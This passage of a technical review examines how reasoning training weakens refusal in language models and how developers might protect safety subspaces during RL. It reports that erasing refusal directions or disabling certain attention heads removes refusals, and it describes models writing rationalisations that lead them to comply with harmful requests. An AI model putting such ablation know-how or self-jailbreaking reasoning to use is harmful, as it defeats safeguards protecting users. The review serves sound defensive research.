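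| Model | Reasoning training | All answers | Same chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT and RL, including safety training | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop comes from sample size, because five scores tend to have a smaller standard deviation than 25. If every answer had the same 5% chance of complying, the average standard deviation would fall by more than 40% even if the chain had no effect. The fifteenfold drop in GPT-OSS-20B is much too large for sample size to explain. In the distilled models, the chain also clearly determines the outcome on some prompts. On one request, five chains from the Llama model led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation among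 answers that shared a chain.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the point in the chain where the outcome settles. They cut each chain after every sentence and let the model finish it ten times from each cut. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often settled after the first sentence. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

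This test used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome varied between chains but very little within the same chain. These prompts are not typical, since Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B refused many others regardless of the chain.

### A single direction controls refusal less reliably

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed two refusal directions for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations throughout the chain of thought. They erased each direction in turn and tested 24 requests that all four models normally refuse. The average compliance scores were:

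| Model | End-of-prompt direction erased | Chain-of-thought direction erased |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

They conclude that a single direction controls refusal less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Erasing it also damaged other abilities more, typically lowering scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. The place of measurement can matter a lot, since erasing the direction measured at the end of the prompt left most of the Llama model's resistance intact.

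The 0.56 for GPT-OSS-20B is misleading because about 40% of its responses never finished and counted as zero. The finished ones must have averaged about 0.94, so the erasure removed refusal but also disrupted the model's output. On a wider set of 487 prompts, erasing either direction reduced refusals to about 10% or less in all four models. A single direction therefore still has a large effect on refusal in reasoning models.

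The end-of-prompt and chain-of-thought directions generally had low cosine similarity. Some of the difference may come from the examples, since the first direction was computed by comparing whole prompts and the second by comparing individual chains. Even so, a direction measured only at the end of the prompt may not separate refusal from compliance during reasoning.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the last layer's activation at the end of the chain of thought, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during reasoning and plateaued at about the level seen in well-aligned models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, where a fixed marker closes the chain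 of thought. Yin and colleagues call this the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

The probe had a validation accuracy above 95%, but the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and the other answers came from harmless ones. The probe may therefore partly detect harmful requests rather than an approaching refusal. If so, the plateau shows only that the model still represents the request as harmful, not that it is going to refuse.

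To find the cause of the cliff, the researchers examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They applied the probe separately to each head's output at the cliff. A small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. Switching off the most suppressive heads, with a cut-off of 3%, reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. This is good evidence that the heads affect refusal. The researchers warn that such interventions can harm other abilities and that switching off too many heads can make the output collapse.

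Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose data for repairing safety. They ranked 40,000 safety examples by the gap between the plateau and the final refusal score, then fine-tuned on the 700 with the largest gaps, about 1.7% of the data. The table shows attack success rates on direct requests from JailbreakBench and on the more adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak.

| Model and benchmark | Before | 700 examples | All 40,000 |
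|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

The smaller set achieved most of the improvement with less loss of general ability. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by about 1 point, compared with 2 to 2.5 points for the full set. But the other selection methods tested used about 5,600 and 21,600 examples, so the comparison does not show whether 700 random examples would have worked equally well. They might have, since Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, raised refusal above 95% by adding only 50 examples of safety reasoning to a model's training data.

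### Different instruments, different turning points

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied the same two distilled models and found that their refusal signal fell at the start of the reasoning chain rather than the end. The signal stayed fairly strong while the model read a harmful prompt, then dropped at the first token the model generated.

The two results probably differ because the papers used different measurement methods. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the reasoning model's own activations at the end of the chain, while Yang and colleagues took refusal vectors from a chat model of the same family. Yong and Bach found that such choices matter a lot in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by SFT. A harmfulness direction computed from prompt tokens indicated strong recognition of harm at the end of harmful prompts, but one computed from response tokens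 gave a reading with the opposite sign.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give the best reason to keep measuring near the end of the prompt. They trained a probe to predict from the activation at the first token of the reasoning chain whether the final answer would be a refusal. In four models, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliant answer) was between 0.84 and 0.95. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

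Once a model had written the first 20% of its chain of thought, different continuations rarely changed whether it refused. Turning reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. For most requests, the chain of thought seems to make little difference to whether the model refuses.

However, an outcome can be predictable before it is decided, for instance because some requests are more obviously harmful than others. Also, 20% of a 2,000-token chain is still 400 tokens, far longer than a typical refusal. Ri and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so they did not test an older direction.

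### What the training histories say about RL

Most of this evidence concerns models distilled through SFT. DeepSeek fine-tuned the R1-distilled models on about 800,000 outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and did not train them with RL. The early settling in the Llama model is therefore weak evidence about the effects of long reasoning RL. GPT-OSS-20B did have RL, but it is larger, and OpenAI also trained it to reason about safety rules in its chain of thought. Either difference could explain why its outcomes settle more gradually.

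Yin and colleagues included models that they list as trained with RLVR: QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4. But Ri and colleagues describe Phi-4-Reasoning as trained only with SFT, and Yin and colleagues tested their repair only on distilled models.

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus adds an RLVR stage to Phi-4-Reasoning, so comparing the two is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. In both models, activations separated eventual refusals from compliant answers well at the start of the reasoning chain, poorly in the middle and well again at the end. RLVR therefore did not visibly move the decision to another part of the chain. However, this is only one pair of models, and the similar pattern does not show that the underlying directions stayed the same.

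Yong and Bach found that after RL, as after SFT, models can produce reasoning that leads them to comply with harmful requests. One of the RL models was the ProRL model, which could have acquired this behavior from its distilled starting point. UniReason-Qwen3-14B, which they list as trained with RL alone, is better evidence that RL can produce the behavior. They did most of their activation analysis on s1.1-7B, an SFT model, so their internal explanation again applies mainly to SFT.

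### A Fisher matrix from ten-token refusals

The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If a weight affects none of the tokens in a ten-token response, the derivative for that weight is zero, and so are its row and column in the Fisher matrix.

Suppose weight a controls a short, immediate refusal, while weight b equals the log-odds of refusing after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. If RL lowers b from 2 to −1, the refusal rate after reasoning falls from 88% to 27%. A penalty built from ten-token refusals does not increase, although the KL divergence between the refusal decisions before and after RL is 0.83 nats. A projection that blocks movement along a does not prevent the change either.

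In this example, the estimate fails because the model now makes its decision in a context that the estimate never covered, not because the protected direction has rotated. Recomputing the matrix at every step would not help if the developer kept using the same short refusals, because b's importance would still be zero.

Real models reuse their weights at every token, so very few weights would have an importance of exactly zero. But the heads that Yin and colleagues found act at the end of a reasoning chain, where they can use what the model has just written, so a refusal with no chain does not test that function. None of these studies compared a Fisher matrix computed from short refusals with one computed from full chains, which would show how much the leading directions differ.

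The mismatch may be larger for models that learn safety through reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) used verifiable rewards to train such a model. On safety prompts, the trained model's output distribution stayed far from the base model's across many token positions, not just the first few.

Simply replacing short refusals with full chains can also give the reasoning too much weight. When the model samples its own responses, the expected Fisher matrix sums each token's contribution. If every token contributes equally, 2,000 reasoning tokens outweigh a ten-token refusal by 200 to 1, and the leading eigenvectors mostly describe how the model words its reasoning.

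One solution is to compute the matrix only for the choice between refusing and complying, as in the earlier formula for the refusal signal, but with P as the probability that the model refuses after reasoning. The matrix then ignores changes in wording that don't affect whether the model refuses. Estimating it takes a lot of compute because P depends on all the reasoning chains the model might write, so the developer has to sample many for each prompt.

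### Whether recognising harm is enough

Yong and Bach asked several reasoning models to classify harmful requests, and the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This result could support the use of fixed estimates, because it suggests that reasoning training leaves the harm signal intact. However, the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would also have done well.

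Steering experiments give stronger evidence that the chat models' refusal vectors still affect refusal in the distilled models. When Yang and colleagues added these vectors to the distilled models' activations, attack success fell from 45% to 21% in the Llama model and from 59% to 27% in the Qwen model. Subtracting them raised it to 75% and 87%, respectively. However, the chat models are related to the distilled models but are not the checkpoints from which distillation started.

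The s1.1-7B model is a cleaner test because its developers fine-tuned it directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yong and Bach took a harmfulness direction from that chat model and restored refusals in s1.1-7B by strengthening the direction partway through its chain of thought. At least one activation direction therefore remained useful after SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples.

The same experiments show how a model can comply even when the direction remains intact. After s1.1-7B wrote a sentence rationalising compliance, its activation along the harmfulness direction fell by 2.9 on average, while its activation along a separate compliance direction rose by 3.1. When the researchers had the model rewrite that sentence without the rationalisation, the changes were only 0.1 and −0.2, respectively. The weights are the same in both cases, so the text the model writes can weaken the harmfulness signal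 without any change in the weights.

Later layers can also override a harm signal that is still present. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Changing how the model ran a single later layer could still switch it between refusing and complying on requests that the probe strongly identified as harmful.

The old directions are therefore probably necessary for refusal but not sufficient. Protecting them would help preserve the model's recognition of harm, but RL could still change what the model writes after recognising harm and how later layers use the signal. To protect those steps as well, a developer would have to include full chains of thought in the safety estimate.

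## Recomputing the protected directions during training

A safety estimate built from full chains of thought covers how a reasoning model refuses, but it describes only the weights at which the developer computed it. The developer can therefore recompute it periodically during training. In short supervised runs, this works much better than using one estimate throughout. It also adds a risk, because recomputing the estimate on a model that has already lost some of its safety training can lead the developer to protect the wrong behaviour.

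### A running sum of Fisher matrices

EWC, the source of AlignGuard-LoRA's fixed Fisher penalty, stores a matrix and a set of old weights for every task it protects. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, replaced these with a single running sum, a method they call online EWC. After task i, the sum becomes

F*ᵢ = γF*ᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the Fisher matrix for the task just learned, and γ is a number below 1 that makes older matrices fade. The penalty on the next task uses this sum and measures movement from the most recent weights.

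Suppose a developer used this rule in a long RL run, with γ = 0.9 and a refresh every 100 steps. After 3,000 steps, the aligned model's matrix would make up about 0.4% of the sum if all the matrices were equal in magnitude. If curvature had grown during training, that matrix's share would be smaller. Schwarz and colleagues normalise the matrices so that each task counts equally, which would correct for the growth in curvature but not for the repeated multiplication by γ.

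Moving the centre of the penalty is more dangerous. Schwarz and colleagues warn that the model will remember older tasks less well, because nothing ties it to the weights it had when it learned them. In the three-weight example for AlignGuard-LoRA, a constant push moved the third weight by 0.16 before the penalty stopped it. If the developer re-centred the penalty after each such move, the weight would move by 4.8 over 30 refreshes, even if its importance stayed the same, and refusal would fall from 50% to below 1%.

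Online EWC doesn't recompute the old matrices either. Schwarz and colleagues say the matrices should be recomputed at the new weights, but consider this infeasible. Recomputing is more feasible for safety, because a developer has one old task to protect and usually still has its prompts.

### How soon a fixed basis stops working

The most direct test of refresh frequency comes from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), protects general ability during safety training, the reverse of the case here. It works as follows:

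1. Every K steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each of two small datasets, one of helpful answers and one of truthful answers.
2. Turn the two gradients into an orthonormal basis U, by subtracting from the second the part that lies along the first and scaling both to length 1.
3. At every training step, replace the safety gradient g with g − U(Uᵀg) before updating the weights.

If U contains only the vector (1, 0) and g is (3, 4), the update follows (0, 4). To first order, this update does not change the losses on the general data, but that holds only near the weights where U was computed.

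Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, which took about 234 steps of SFT or 78 of DPO. The table shows scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

| Basis | SimpleQA, SFT | IFEval, SFT | SimpleQA, DPO | IFEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 3.33 | 64.33 |
| No projection | 0.79 | 57.30 | 1.57 | 63.22 |
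| Computed once | 1.02 | 58.04 | 1.50 | 60.81 |
| Every 30 steps | 3.61 | 63.03 | – | – |
| Every 15 steps | 3.56 | 64.14 | – | – |
| Every 10 steps | – | – | 2.91 | 61.92 |
| Every 5 steps | 3.68 | 61.92 | 3.35 | 63.40 |
| Every 2 steps | – | – | 3.49 | 59.89 |

On SimpleQA, a basis computed once recovered only about 9% of the loss in SFT and none of it in DPO. Refreshing the basis every 30 steps recovered all of the loss in SFT. In DPO, refreshing every 10 steps recovered about three quarters, and refreshing every 5 steps recovered all of it. The other scores varied less regularly with refresh frequency. IFEval was lowest in DPO with the most frequent refresh, and MMLU was highest with the fixed basis in both SFT and DPO.

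These numbers probably overstate how fast a safety subspace becomes outdated. Each refresh also draws new examples, so part of the benefit of refreshing may come from covering more directions over time. Drawing new examples but computing their gradients at the starting weights would separate the two effects. The basis contains just two loss gradients, and a loss gradient can change direction quickly when the model is near a minimum. The leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix summarise many gradients and are likely to change direction more slowly.

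The best K for SFT or DPO is also a poor guide for RLVR, whose updates are often much smaller. Springer and colleagues' rotation bound depends on how far the weights have moved, so scheduling refreshes by that distance would make more sense than scheduling them by number of steps.

To use OGPSA during reasoning training, a developer would compute the basis from the gradients of refusals and remove the part of the RLVR gradient that lies along it. Confident refusals have near-zero gradients, and scaling these to length 1 restores their size but leaves their direction noisy. Sun and colleagues also drop gradients that add too little to the basis, which could discard some safety gradients.

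### Forgetting over 2,700 steps of RL

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, studied much longer training. They trained vision-language models on five tasks in turn: medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The 4-billion-parameter model had 2,700 RL steps in total, nearly as many as the ProRL run. Its average accuracy was:

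| Training | Just after learning each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related RL method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| GSPO with protected weights (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL caused less forgetting than SFT but still caused a lot. In the 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO training on the later tasks cut navigation accuracy from 54.8% to 17.1%. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts raised the larger model's final accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered the smaller model's by 2.0.

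Luo and colleagues argue that this penalty measures change on the wrong prompts. They prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of 2,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.00001 nats per token limits the fall to 10 points. At 0.0001 nats, the limit is 32 points.

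Their own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), needs neither old prompts nor a Fisher matrix. After each task, it finds the weights that moved most in each matrix (the top 2.5% in the 4-billion-parameter model) and adds them to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the absolute movement of these weights from the latest checkpoint. The justification is a formula for the expected squared movement of weight k:

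E[(Δθₖ)²] = η²σ²CₖFₖ

Here η is the learning rate, σ² is the mean squared advantage, Fₖ is the weight's Fisher importance, and Cₖ depends on how consistently the reward pushes the weight one way. If Cₖ is similar for all weights, the most important weights move the most. If one weight is four times as important as another but has one fifth of its Cₖ, the less important weight moves further.

The derivation treats the policy and the Fisher diagonal as fixed during the 300 to 600 steps the model took to learn a task, so it assumes the stability in question here. It also assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient and so removes much of the link between movement and Fisher importance. The support for using movement as a proxy therefore comes from the experiments.

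Those experiments include the control missing from AlignGuard-LoRA and ProCon, which is to protect the same number of randomly chosen weights. This gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than no protection, while protecting the weights that moved most gave 67.3%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal. Penalising squared movement, as EWC does, gave only 57.4%, although this version treated all protected weights as equally important.

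CPO never removes a weight from the protected set, so the weights it chose after the first 300 steps stayed protected for the next 2,400. Forgetting averaged only 2.4 points. This result is good evidence that a set of important weights can remain useful through long RL, even though the penalty's centre moved after every task. But Luo and colleagues tested task skills, not refusal. To apply the method to safety, a developer would look for the weights that moved most during safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues built their candidate safety subspace from the same kind of weight change and found that the subspace also mattered for mathematics. The weights that move most during RLVR itself would be a poor choice, because protecting them would preserve the new reasoning skills.

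### A direction held fixed during reasoning training

A fixed direction in activations has also worked, at least in supervised training. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a stock refusal and a compliant answer. The safety direction in each layer is the difference between the mean activations for the refusals and for the compliant answers. They computed it only once, on the chat model. During LoRA fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples, they penalised the squared movement of activations along this direction in selected layers.

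In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 13.3% to 25.3%, and the penalty lowered it to 11.3%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the first penalty, applied to layers 20 to 26, lowered it only to 18.7%. Movement along the direction had almost stopped in those layers but continued at full strength in later ones. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the share back to 10.0%.

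Recomputing the direction in the same seven layers would probably not have helped with that first failure, since the damage had moved outside them, but a developer could easily blame a stale estimate. But covering more layers is not always better. When Zhu, Zhao and colleagues extended the 7-billion-parameter model's penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23, harmful answers rose to 19.3%.

The penalty also made the two models safer in different ways. The smaller model wrote out its reasoning in every response, and its share of harmful responses fell from 42% to 10%. The larger model reasoned at length in only 18% of its responses to harmful requests, down from 60%. When it did reason at length, 42% of its responses were harmful, compared with 39% without the penalty. The larger model's safety gain might not survive long reasoning RL, which could make it reason at length more often again.

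The penalty uses only reasoning examples. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues argue that it should carry over to harmful prompts because the same LoRA weight change ΔW applies to every input. But ΔW changes a layer's output by ΔWh, which depends on the input's activations h, so the results on harmful prompts are better evidence than this argument. Those results cover only two models, because none of the others they fine-tuned both lost safety and kept its reasoning ability.

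### When a refresh protects the damage

Suppose the refusal rate has fallen from 98% to 50% before a developer recomputes the Fisher matrix. If the developer samples responses from the current model, half of them comply, and the new matrix measures which weight changes would alter that mixture. A penalty centred on the current weights will then hold the refusal rate near 50%. A projection also hinders repair, because it blocks movement both ways along a protected direction, including movement that would restore refusal.

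The damage may be too gradual to notice. Wang and colleagues describe the drift they found in Qwen3-8B as cumulative. A loss of half a percentage point between refreshes would add up to 15 points after 30 refreshes.

One remedy is to compute the gradients on a fixed set of safety prompts and refusals written by the aligned model. These gradients still identify how to make refusal more or less likely, even after the model has started to comply. The developer can also remove only the part of an update that makes these refusals less likely, so that training can still restore refusal. However, the old refusals contain no chain of thought. The current model could write the reasoning before each fixed refusal, but the combined text may be something it would almost never produce.

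Averaging old and new matrices slows the contamination but doesn't prevent it. Giving the aligned model's matrix a constant share of the average, such as half, at least keeps it from fading as it does in online EWC. With projections, the developer can keep the old basis vectors and add new ones. Adding ten vectors at each of 30 refreshes would use up a negligible share of a 7-billion-parameter model's directions, but storing all 300 in full at two bytes per number would take 4.2 terabytes.

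A developer can also refresh the protected directions only when the model passes a safety test, and otherwise return to the last checkpoint that passed. Passing is a reason to trust the new estimate of the directions, but not the previous one. The test has to compare each checkpoint with the aligned model, because allowing a one-point loss from each checkpoint to the next would permit a 30-point loss over 30 refreshes. Small losses are also hard to detect, since an attack success rate of 10% on the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

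The most direct remedy is to stop re-centring. A developer could keep a frozen copy of the aligned model and penalise the KL divergence from it on safety prompts, which is close to what Luo and colleagues' bound requires. This penalty doesn't rely on a Fisher matrix that can become outdated, but its prompts and responses can still miss new ways of complying with harmful requests. Luo and colleagues rule this option out partly because old training data are often unavailable, which is less of a problem for a developer with its own safety prompts. The penalty also requires extra computation on those prompts at every step.

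### The cost over long chains of thought

A forward and backward pass takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. The reasoning examples that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used averaged 2,408 tokens, so computing the gradient for one example of that length on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 10¹⁴ operations. Computing gradients for 256 such chains would take roughly a minute on one processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, plus the time to generate the chains.

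If each RL step trains on 512 answers of this length, a refresh takes about half as much compute as a step. Refreshing every 100 steps would add 0.5% to the compute, and refreshing every five steps would add 10%. Estimating the gradient of the overall probability of refusal would take more compute. With 16 chains for each of the 256 prompts, refreshing every 100 steps would add 8%.

Actual overheads can be larger than such counts suggest. OGPSA processed only 11% more tokens than ordinary SFT but took 61% longer (2 hours 56 minutes versus 1 hour 49 minutes). Computing a Fisher matrix also requires a separate gradient for each response, whereas ordinary training sums the gradients over a batch.

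The projection itself need not add much computation. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates that it takes on the order of d³ operations, compared with n²d + nd² for a forward and backward pass, where d is the layer width and n is the number of tokens. With d = 4,096 and n = 2,408, the two are nearly equal, so projecting an update takes roughly as much computation as processing one answer.

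That method uses RL to improve safety and projects the updates to preserve general ability. *SAVeR²* comes closer to recomputing the protected directions during RLVR, because it trains safety and reasoning together and projects the safety gradient using the current reasoning gradient. It too protects reasoning from safety training. Its guarantee is only first-order, and the bound on the remaining error grows with the sum of the squared learning rates over the run. When the two gradients conflict severely, the projection can also remove much of the safety gradient. No published method appears to recompute a safety subspace during RLVR and remove it from the reasoning update.
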